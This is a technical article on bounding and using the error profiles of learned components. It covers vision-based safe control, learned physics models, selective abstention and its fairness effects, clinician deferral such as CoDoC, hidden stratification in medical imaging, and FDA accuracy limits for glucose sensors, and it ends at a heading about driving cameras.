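A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, extracts features from each image, which is at least 512 by 512 pixels. A smaller network compresses these features to a reduced observation, which has three numbers for a simulated car and five for a quadrotor. Training makes these numbers match Cx, a linear function of the state x, as closely as possible. It also favours choices of C that allow the state to be recovered from several images. For the car, C ignores speed, so the controller has to estimate it from how the numbers change.

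*An error envelope.* The researchers measure the difference rᵢ between the reduced observation and Cxᵢ at known states xᵢ. They then fit a polynomial b(x) that lies as low as possible while staying above most of these differences. Apart from a small penalty on large coefficients, the fit minimizes

Σ b(xᵢ) + μ Σ ξᵢ, subject to b(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The variable ξᵢ allows a point to lie above the envelope with a penalty μ. For the car, b is a third-degree polynomial in its two position coordinates.

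The design method chooses the path and the feedback together. Each command is a planned command plus a weighted sum of all earlier differences between the actual and expected observations. Optimizing the weights directly is difficult, so *system level synthesis* optimizes the responses Φ, which describe how a disturbance or measurement error at step j affects the state at step k. The weights can then be computed from these responses.

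*Tightened constraints.* For a limit on one position coordinate, the plan must satisfy, at every step k,

planned position + Σⱼ (|Φʷₖⱼ| σⱼ + |Φᵉₖⱼ| bⱼ) ≤ limit

Here σⱼ bounds the outside disturbance at step j, and bⱼ is the envelope at the planned state for that step, with an allowance for nearby states. Φʷ is the response to disturbances, and Φᵉ is the response to measurement errors. If a measurement error at one step moves the vehicle by half the error's size at a later step, an error bound of 0.2 m reduces the clearance there by 0.1 m.

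The sum is the half-width of the tube of possible states. The optimizer can narrow the tube by making the controller react less to poor measurements or by moving the path to where b is small. It also penalizes wide tubes directly. The software repeatedly simplifies the problem around its current plan, solves that version and updates the plan. This took 3.6 seconds for the car but more than three hours for a humanoid robot with 59 state variables. The procedure is partly heuristic and may not find the best plan.

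### How often the limits were broken

Leeman and colleagues compared VISION-SLS with two other controllers. The first plans as if observations were perfect and computes the tube afterwards. The second seeks better observations but doesn't tighten the constraints. Each controller made 50 runs from each of 15 starting states, and the table gives the share of runs that broke a constraint:

| Test | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect observations | Seeks information, no margins |
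|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Quadrotor, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the light-dark test, the start and the goal lie on a line where the position error can be 0.08 units. VISION-SLS leaves this line to visit an area where the error is close to zero, then goes to the goal. In the car test, an almost opaque patch hides the middle of a parking lot from the camera, and VISION-SLS drives around the patch.

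In all four tests, seeking information without safety margins was worse than ignoring information, so a better view evidently doesn't help if the path still runs right along a limit.

On the car task, a barrier-function controller adapted from earlier work violated a constraint in 27.9% of runs. The controller didn't account for errors in its learned estimate of the distance to obstacles, so the result doesn't show that VISION-SLS would outperform a measurement-robust filter.

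The hardware test provides little evidence about steering towards better views. A small wheeled robot crossed an office three times using its camera and stayed within the computed tube each time. But the error bound was the same everywhere, so it gave the planner no basis for preferring routes with better views. Three successes are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

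### Why a fitted envelope leaves some violations

The theorem behind VISION-SLS guarantees that no constraint is broken as long as every error stays within the envelope. The researchers fitted the envelope to data without proving that it contains every error, and the car broke a constraint in about 12 of 750 runs. At 500 randomly chosen test states, an envelope fitted to 50 points covered 91.4% of the errors. Envelopes fitted to 500 and 1,500 points both covered 99%.

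The lack of further improvement suggests that more data alone won't close the gap. By design, the fit leaves some points above the envelope, and a smooth polynomial can't follow the sharp edge of the hidden patch. If errors were independent, a car making 30 observations per run would stay within a 99% envelope for the whole run only 74% of the time. Most errors outside the envelope were therefore probably harmless, because they were small, brief or in a safe direction.

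The planner approximates the nonlinear physics with a linear model around the planned path, and the theorem also requires a bound on the error of this approximation. The experiments omitted that bound for simplicity, so some violations could occur even with a perfect envelope.

Conformal calibration could give a stated probability that the envelope holds for a whole run. But the envelope determines the path, so enlarging it changes the controller and requires new calibration runs.

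### Contraction-based planning

Chou and colleagues plan from images for nonlinear systems by using *contraction*, the property that a controller makes nearby paths converge at a known rate. Let c be the system's distance from its planned path and e the estimation error, each measured on a suitable scale. Leaving out disturbances, their bounds have the form

dc/dt ≤ −λ₁c + Ke

de/dt ≤ −λ₂e + Jε

The controller shrinks c at rate λ₁, and the estimator shrinks e at rate λ₂. K measures how much a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, and J measures how much a perception error of size ε disturbs the estimator. Adding up these changes along a path gives the width of the tube around the path.

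The paper offers three choices for ε. The first is a single bound for the whole trusted region, which is simple but too large if the error has a few peaks. The second is the error near the planned path plus the slope S times the tube's width. The third is the largest training error inside the tube plus a fixed allowance for the gaps between data points. With the second choice, the width stays bounded on long paths only if KJS < λ₁λ₂, which is another form of the small-gain condition.

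The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the starting state. It rejects any branch whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the region where the bounds hold. Unlike VISION-SLS, it accepts the first path that reaches the goal, so it avoids poorly seen areas only when the tube would not fit.

In simulation, a car using this planner ended its runs with, on average, 0.18 times its initial deviation from the path. The average was 17 times for a version that could leave the trusted region and 1.5 times for one that assumed perfect estimates. Results varied very widely across runs for both alternatives, so a few extreme runs probably dominate their averages. The guarantee is probabilistic because K, S and the other constants are estimates from samples.

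### Learned models of the physics

The same approach works when the learned component is a model of the physics. MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, learns such a model from recorded data and trains a controller inside it. Training tends to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by choosing actions that earn a high reward only in the model. MOPO therefore replaces the reward r with

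r(x, u) − λd(x, u)

where d estimates the model's error for that state and command, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If d is a true bound on the error and λ is large enough, the controller's real performance is at least as good as its penalized score in the model. In practice, MOPO takes d from the spread that several networks predict, which does not guarantee a bound.

MOReL, from the same year, ends a simulated run with a large penalty when its models disagree too much. COMBO (2021) lowers the predicted value of simulated states and actions that the data do not support, so it does not need to estimate the error.

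Restricting the planner to states where an error bound holds is safer than using a penalty, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Knuth, Chou and colleagues applied this restriction with learned models of physics in 2021, before the work on images.

### When a detour is worth it

In the doorway example, a detour helps only if the error on arrival is smaller than the clearance and the error on the direct route is larger. If the doorway had 0.6 m of clearance on each side, the robot could drive straight through with its error of 0.5 m. If the lamp were 10 m from the doorway, the error after the detour would grow back to 0.4 m, which is too large for a clearance of 0.3 m.

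The results of Leeman and colleagues fit this reasoning. In the quadrotor test, the controller that assumed perfect observations had wider tubes but still broke no constraint. In the humanoid test, the error bound was the same everywhere, so VISION-SLS and that controller produced the same plan. The benefit appeared only in the light-dark and car tests, where the error varied along the route and the constraints were tight.

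These experiments don't measure how much time a detour adds, because every plan within a test had the same number of steps. A real robot uses more energy on a longer route and may encounter other hazards, such as traffic. The detour may also not give a better view if the profile is out of date, for example because the lamp has broken.

Detours are impossible if the error is large everywhere, as when fog covers the whole route. *ATOM-CBF* similarly objects to methods that try to keep a system away from unfamiliar inputs, since some of these inputs are unavoidable. A wider margin can still keep the vehicle safe, but if the margin leaves no way forward, the vehicle has to stop or hand over control.

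## When the component should abstain

Stopping a vehicle or handing a case to a person causes some loss, so a component should abstain only where answering would cause more. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this trade-off in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. The rule compares the error profile with the loss from abstaining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability that the component's answer is wrong at x. Answering at x costs p(x) on average, and abstaining costs c. If the choice at one x doesn't affect the cost at any other, taking the cheaper option at each x gives the lowest average cost:

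abstain where p(x) > c

If a doctor's check of an X-ray costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the model should abstain on every X-ray where its chance of error is above 10%.

For numerical estimates, Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, use the squared error as the cost of answering. Its average at x is

σ²(x) + (f̂(x) − f(x))²

where f̂(x) is the estimate, f(x) is the mean of the true value given x, and σ²(x) is the variance around that mean. The best possible estimate is f(x) itself, which makes the second term zero. The optimal rule is then to answer only where σ²(x) is below c. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derive the same kind of rule for a fixed share of abstentions. They set the variance threshold so that the chosen share of cases lies above it, which takes no further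 cases with known answers.

Real estimators also have bias, which variance doesn't measure. The first version of estimator B reads exactly 0.82 m too high beside the wall. This error has no spread, so a rule based on variance alone would let B answer there. The engineer therefore has to compare c with the whole expected squared error.

### Answer rate and selective risk

Two numbers describe how well a component abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases that it answers. This has nothing to do with the coverage of an error bound, so *answer rate* is a clearer name for it. *Selective risk* is the average loss among the answered cases. With g(x) equal to 1 where the component answers and 0 where it abstains, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines it as

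selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If B abstains beside the wall, its answer rate falls to 90% and its average error falls from 0.10 m to 0.02 m.

Most classifiers that can abstain do so when their confidence is below a threshold, and raising the threshold gives fewer answers but higher accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this trade-off with the best one possible. If a model gets 70% of questions right and is more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one, it can answer 70% of the questions without error. Real models fall short of this because some questions are inherently unpredictable, the models are too simple, their confidence ranks cases in the wrong order, the data are limited, or deployment differs from training.

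For deciding which questions to answer, the order in which confidence ranks them matters more than the confidence values. In the earlier example, a model has 70% confidence on two equally common kinds of question, but gets 90% of one kind right and 50% of the other. If it answers half of all questions, it gets 70% right, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Rescaling the confidence doesn't help, because both kinds still receive the same value. A score that ranked the more accurate kind higher would raise the accuracy to 90%. In their experiments, Rabanser and Papernot found that the standard rescaling method improved calibration but not the order.

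### What a wrong profile does to the rule

Estimates of p(x) or σ²(x) are least reliable where there are few data, and a variance estimate that is too low there makes the component answer when it should abstain. Noskov and colleagues therefore require statistical evidence that the variance is below c. If about m training cases lie close to x, a version of their test with a 5% significance level lets the component answer only when

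estimated variance ≤ c(1 − 1.64√(2/m))

With 200 nearby cases, the component answers only if the variance estimate is below 0.84c. With 20, the estimate must be below 0.48c, and with five or fewer the component always abstains. The test leads to more unnecessary abstentions but fewer bad answers. It assumes that the variance changes smoothly with x, and its 5% error rate is exact only in the limit of large samples.

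A profile can also be right on average but wrong for a group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of images and text. In each, networks tend to rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't cause it. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated.

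Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy:

- On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Jones and colleagues reduced the answer rate from 100% to 50%. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The gap grew from 12 points to 20.
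- On CelebA, which asks for the hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group *fell* as the network abstained more.
- On the other three datasets, including the chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Abstaining on low-confidence answers can lower a group's accuracy when the component is confident in many of its wrong answers. An answer's *margin* is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold t removes the answers with margins between −t and t. If the margins in a large group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, accuracy is 84% with no abstention and 96% with t = 1. In a small group with mean −0.25 and the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones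 and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, abstention raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below 50%.

Abstaining more often can also increase a regression model's error for a minority group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a model of medical expenses abstained more, its error fell for women, the larger group in the data, and rose for men. The paper reproduces the effect with two inputs between 0 and 1. In 90% of cases the variance of the outcome rises with the second input, and in the other 10% it falls. When both inputs are zero, the pooled variance is 0.015 but the minority's variance is 0.15. A rule that abstains when pooled variance is high therefore tends to keep answering when the second input is low, which is where its predictions are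 worst for the minority.

### Abstention that works for every group

Jones and colleagues had some success by changing the training instead of the threshold. They trained networks to minimize the loss in the worst group, which made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. The method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new cases.

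Shah and colleagues prove that if the mean and variance of the outcome, given the features that the model uses, are the same in all groups, then every group's error falls as the model abstains more. This condition is hard to meet exactly, so they train networks to come close to it.

A component that is equally accurate for every group may still abstain far more often for one of them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that deferring uncertain cases to people is not neutral, because uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) likewise finds that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most. It proposes deciding these subgroups' cases by consistency with the broader groups that contain them, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every fixed answer.

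Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, set a limit on abstentions in each of many overlapping groups. They consider yes-or-no questions and a chosen class of simple classifiers, such as small decision trees. Their method guarantees two things, up to a tolerance ε:

1. Wrong answers make up at most a share ε of all cases.
2. In each group, the component abstains no more often than the best error-free combination of simple classifiers for that group. The excess is at most ε, again as a share of all cases.

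The method trains a predictor whose probabilities are calibrated overall and whose average error is close to zero on every combination of a group and a simple classifier. It then abstains whenever the predicted probability lies between ε and 1 − ε. A single predictor works for all the groups and also gives a form of group-conditional coverage.

The guarantee is weak for small groups because ε is a share of *all* cases. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population could receive only wrong answers or only abstentions. The guarantee is also vacuous for a group if no simple classifier can answer any of its cases without error, since the best error-free combination then always abstains. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their algorithms only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how often either limit matters in practice.

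### Flagging predictions by their likely loss

Locus is a method that estimates the component's loss directly, including the part that comes from bias. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, describe it for any fixed predictor:

1. On one half of the calibration data, fit a model of how the loss Z depends on the input x.
2. On the other half, use conformal prediction to turn that model into a bound U(x), which Z exceeds with probability at most a.
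3. Choose the largest acceptable loss T. Accept the prediction if U(x) ≤ T, and flag it for review otherwise.

In one example on house prices, T was $70,000. The estimated standard deviation of one house's price was only about $17,000, so the prediction looked safe. The bound from Locus was about $189,000, which is above T, so the method flagged the prediction. The prediction was off by about $188,000.

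The guarantee follows in one step. If Locus accepts a prediction and its loss exceeds T, the loss also exceeds U(x), and this happens with probability at most a. Therefore

P(accepted and Z > T) ≤ a

This guarantee limits bad accepted predictions to a share *a* of all cases, so the failure rate among accepted predictions can be as high as *a* divided by the share accepted. With *a* = 10%, a rule that accepts 20% of cases could be wrong on half of the cases it accepts, and one that accepts 10% could be wrong on all of them.

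Barreto and colleagues tested Locus on 13 datasets with a = 10%, and set T so that about 30% of all losses exceeded it. Where Locus accepted a substantial share of the predictions, it did much better than the guarantee requires. On one dataset it accepted 53% of them, and only 2.3% of those had a large loss. But each of the two basic versions accepted fewer than 1% of the predictions on six datasets.

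They also adjusted the threshold to accept about 70% of predictions and compared the result with a rule based on estimated variance. Locus had fewer large losses on nearly every dataset, but the comparison favored it because the variance rule often accepted more than 70% of predictions, and as much as 88% on the dataset where the difference was largest. On a protein dataset where the two rules accepted similar shares, large losses made up 23.6% of accepted predictions with Locus and 27.4% with the variance rule.

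Another procedure limits the failure rate among accepted predictions by choosing the threshold on a validation set. It needs a lot of data because it has to account for every threshold it might choose. With 1,000 validation cases and 95% confidence, its formula can't certify a failure rate below about 23%, even if the component answers every case without a large loss. An engineer who fixes the threshold in advance can use the rule of three instead. If 500 accepted cases contain no large loss, the failure rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

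### The second error profile

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every abstention, but the person or system that takes over also makes errors, and these depend on the state too. Let q(x) be the fallback's probability of error at x, and k the cost of using it, such as a doctor's time. The component should then abstain where

p(x) > q(x) + k

Suppose a diagnostic model and a doctor have these error rates:

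| Kind of image | Share of cases | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Blurred | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Clear, with a rare condition | 10% | 8% | 3% |

The model alone is wrong in 3.9% of cases and the doctor alone in 6.0%. With c = 10%, Chow's rule sends the blurred images to the doctor because the model is most uncertain about them, but the blur hinders the doctor too, and the error rate rises to 4.9%. If the two profiles are compared instead (with k close to zero), the doctor gets the images with the rare condition, and the error rate falls to 3.4%. The example shows that a fallback can be useful even if it is less accurate than the component on average.

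*Learning to defer* means learning this comparison from cases that both the component and the person have judged and whose correct answers are known.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presents CoDoC, the best-known medical example. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and needs no access to the images or the model's internals. For each past case, it uses the model's score z for the likelihood of disease, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. For a new patient, it uses only z to decide whether to accept the model's answer or defer to a clinician.

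Deferring changes the result only when the clinician disagrees with the model. Suppose z is high enough for the model to report disease. If the clinician disagrees, deferring removes a false alarm if the patient is healthy and misses a case if the patient is ill. Let λ be the weight on *sensitivity* (the share of ill patients found) and 1 − λ the weight on *specificity* (the share of healthy patients cleared). CoDoC should defer at z if

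(1 − λ) P(z, clinician reports no disease | healthy) > λ P(z, clinician reports no disease | ill)

The condition for low scores is the same, with ill and healthy patients swapped. CoDoC estimates these probabilities from past cases and smooths them across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many deferral ranges fit a small dataset equally well, and there is no good way to choose among them.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In UK practice two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

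| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

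The last version reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

In a US dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figure is imprecise.

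The most informative evaluation used chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where five commercial models selected patients for a tuberculosis test. All five were more accurate than the radiologists, but deferring some cases to the radiologists still raised the specificity of three models by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, because the radiologists did better on cases with certain model scores. Deferral didn't improve the other two models. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let the deferral rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test data. Even this rule barely improved on those two models, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much.

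CoDoC's profiles depend only on the score, so it can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if a clinician would be much better at judging one of them. In the UK data, the model had lower specificity than the first reader for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of their cases, although age was not one of its inputs, and recovered much of the loss, but it did not outperform the reader on specificity in that group.

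### From past records to screening programmes

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, stress that the work used only historical data and did not take place in a real clinic. The clinicians in those records were doing their ordinary work. If they saw only the cases a model deferred, they would face a harder mix and might become more cautious or more tired. The deferral rule could therefore change their error profile.

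Screening programmes have since tested AI with more human involvement. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to screening with an AI risk score, in which one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest risk. In the 2025 results, screening with the score detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. The 2026 results covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the score and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

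The German PRAIM study (2025) came closer to deferral. Its system marked mammograms that it rated as clearly normal, warned radiologists who were about to clear a highly suspicious one, and left the uncertain cases to them. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

In both studies, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The studies are good evidence for using a model to direct human attention, but they did not test whether a model can safely clear a patient on its own. CoDoC saves most of its readings by letting the model do this.

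### Abstaining early enough

If a component abstains on an X-ray, a doctor can read it later, but a vehicle keeps moving while the fallback takes over. The fallback's error profile therefore depends on speed, distance and the time available. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), which is 75 m for a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 m/s².

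Suppose the car's camera can see only 60 m in fog. If the car enters the fog at 30 m/s and a stationary lorry appears 60 m ahead, the car will still hit it at 13 m/s even if it immediately brakes at its full 6 m/s². Abstaining when the lorry appears is therefore too late, however accurate the component's confidence is. To stop within 60 m, the car must already be travelling below √(2 × 6 × 60), or about 27 m/s.

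This leaves no time to react. If the fallback takes r seconds to start braking, the car needs

vr + v²/(2b) ≤ 60 m

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 30 m/s | Highest safe speed with 60 m of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 75 m | 26.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 105 m | 21.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 165 m | 14.3 m/s |
| 5 s | 225 m | 10.2 m/s |
| 10 s | 375 m | 5.7 m/s |

The component should therefore abstain while the fallback can still bring the vehicle to a safe state. An engineer can calculate the boundary of the states where this is possible by working backwards from collisions, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but with the fallback in control instead of the normal controller. The trigger must also be something the system can measure in time, such as visibility, because confidence about the lorry is no use as a trigger before the lorry comes into view.

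The table supports the objection that people take over badly at short notice. A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. If that takes ten seconds, the car can safely drive at only 5.7 m/s (about 20 km/h) in this fog. A human driver is therefore a poor fallback for sudden failures at speed, even one who drives better than the software when attentive. The first fallback has to be automatic, such as slowing down, and a person can take over once the situation allows it. The objection is much weaker in screening, where a radiologist can take as long as a case requires.

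The other common objection is that a component that abstains too often is useless. Locus came close to being useless in this way on six datasets, and so did the *ATOM-CBF* filter that left a racing car stuck in 66% of runs. If a camera in a closed loop takes 30 frames per second and the component abstains needlessly in one frame out of 10,000, it will do so about every six minutes. Requiring several doubtful frames in a row would prevent most of these abstentions if false alarms were independent from frame to frame, but a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m in every extra tenth of a second.

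Raising the threshold makes abstentions rarer but lets through more errors, so it is usually better to make each abstention less disruptive. For example, a car that can see 60 m in fog can slow to 20 m/s, and its passengers will still reach their destination. At that speed it needs 33 m to brake, which leaves 27 m, or 1.3 seconds, for an automatic system to react.

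## Accuracy by patient group and operating condition

Regulators deciding whether a medical device or a car is safe face the same problem as the engineer comparing estimators A and B, because a single accuracy figure can hide the cases where errors do harm. Here the regions are types of patient, ranges of a measurement, or weather conditions.

### The chest-drain problem

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, and it can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

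In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects this condition, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

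The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital needs the network for the others. (With the same comparison images throughout, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.91, so the three figures can't rest on quite the same data. The gap between the groups is too large for this to matter much.)

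The paper also reports that 90% of the network's alarms were correct in the group with drains, compared with 60% in the group without. This is weaker evidence, because alarms are less often correct when true cases are rarer. If both figures include the same false alarms, a network that detected cases equally well in both groups would still be correct in only about 69% of its alarms in the group without drains.

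Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the presence of unrecognized subsets of this kind in data *hidden stratification*. They looked for such subsets in three ways. One was *error auditing*, in which a radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Another was *schema completion*, in which an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels them. With this method, they found that a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

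The third way was to let an algorithm group the images by the network's internal features and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the high-error group had drains and 84% of the low-error group did, so a person inspecting the groups would probably have spotted the pattern. On X-rays of limbs, the same algorithm barely separated the known subsets.

### Groups that nobody recorded

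Most medical evaluations split the test data by attributes that the hospital has on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures whose cause lies in the image and appears in no clinical record. Grouping images by a network's internal features can also miss failures, because training removes variation irrelevant to the diagnosis from those features, and the property that explains the errors may be lost with it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that training methods designed to protect the worst-performing group, such as the one Jones and colleagues used, typically assume the groups are already known.

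Even a recorded attribute can give puzzling results. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, published in June 2026, compared intensive-care doctors with language models that accept images. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Task | Image quality | Doctors | Language models |
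|---|---|---|---|
| Where the catheter enters | Good | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| Where the catheter enters | Poor | 96.4% | 51.9% |
| Pneumothorax-related findings | Good | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Pneumothorax-related findings | Poor | 98.6% | 50.0% |

On pneumothorax, the models were too inaccurate to be useful, but they were equally accurate in both groups, so they would have met a requirement of equal accuracy. The doctors appear to have done much better on the poor images, but chance is the most likely explanation. The paper warns that few positive cases remained after the split.

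The reference labels can also be less accurate in some groups than in others. In the limb X-rays, the network's AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal. Some of the network's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

### Separate limits for a glucose sensor

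Glucose sensors are a precedent from outside AI, with a legal limit on error for each region. A person with diabetes wears a sensor that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. In an automated insulin system, a controller uses these estimates to set the dose that a pump delivers. The dose then changes the glucose level that the sensor measures next.

Suppose a controller has a target of 110 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and gives one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL above that, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Real controllers dose more cautiously than this. If the true value is 250 and the sensor reads 15% too high, the patient's glucose falls to about 72 instead of 110. If the sensor reads 40% too high, it falls to 10, which is likely to be fatal. If the sensor reads 40% too low, it falls only to 210, which is unhealthy but far less urgent.

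When glucose is already low, the danger is that the system does nothing. A sensor might usually be off by 5 mg/dL but read 60 mg/dL too high in the 5% of the time when glucose is low. Its average error would be 7.75 mg/dL, slightly lower than that of a sensor that is always off by 8. But at a true value of 50 it would read 110, so no alarm would sound while the patient was in danger of losing consciousness.

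The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sets separate limits by reading. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires the following in a clinical study of adults, with a laboratory blood measurement as the reference:

| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not far from the blood value | Must not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL | Blood value above 180 |
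| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% | (no rule) |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% | Blood value below 70 |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. This pooled limit would be weak by itself, because if low readings made up 5% of the study, every one of them could be wrong and the sensor could still pass.

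The lower 95% confidence bound on the sensor's accuracy must exceed each required percentage, so a small study can't pass by luck. To meet the 98% limit, a study needs at least 149 independent low readings, even if all of them are within 40 mg/dL. Readings taken minutes apart from the same person are not independent, so in practice the study needs more.

Two further rules limit errors about whether glucose is rising or falling. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and at most 1% may show it falling by more than 1 when it is really rising by more than 2. A controller responding to a false rise would add insulin while glucose was falling.

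The limits group cases by the sensor's *reading*, which is what the controller has, so a sensor can pass despite large errors when the true value is low. Suppose a study contains 6,500 middle readings and 300 measurements taken while the true value is below 70. In 30 of those 300, the true value is 50 but the sensor reads 120. The sensor has missed one low in ten, but it can still pass because these errors are only about 0.5% of the middle readings. The FDA partly addresses this by requiring the label to describe the rate of missed alerts and the accuracy in five ranges of *blood* glucose, starting below 54 mg/dL. But the regulation sets no minimum for those figures.

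### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA's general advice on AI is much looser. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is draft guidance with nonbinding recommendations about the evidence a manufacturer should submit. The introduction, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups, for example by race and ethnicity. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, lists the measures the draft mentions, including AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, along with subgroup analysis to check for bias. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

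One reason for the difference is that the glucose regulation covers one type of device with one output, while the draft covers all AI devices. No single limit could suit both a fracture detector and a heart monitor. Regulators would probably have to set binding limits for each type of device, as they did for glucose sensors.

The emphasis on demographic groups can also hide failures that depend on other factors, such as whether a patient has already been treated with a chest drain. An analysis by age, sex and race could have found the pneumothorax network equally accurate in every group even though it did badly on untreated patients of all ages and races.

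### Operating conditions for driving

For automated driving, the list of regions starts from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. A domain might be motorways in daylight, below 100 km/h, without heavy rain. Outside it, the system should hand over control or not start.

ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, deals with dangers that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a lorry against a low sun. The low sun is a *triggering condition*, the standard's term for a condition that sets off such a hazardous response. A triggering condition in effect marks a region of the error profile where the error is large enough to affect the driving. Engineers look for these conditions, test the system in them, and improve the system or exclude the conditions from its domain.

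Excluding an operating condition helps only if the system can tell when the condition is present. A system can use a map to follow a rule about motorways, but if it must not drive in glare or dust, it has to recognize them as it drives.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

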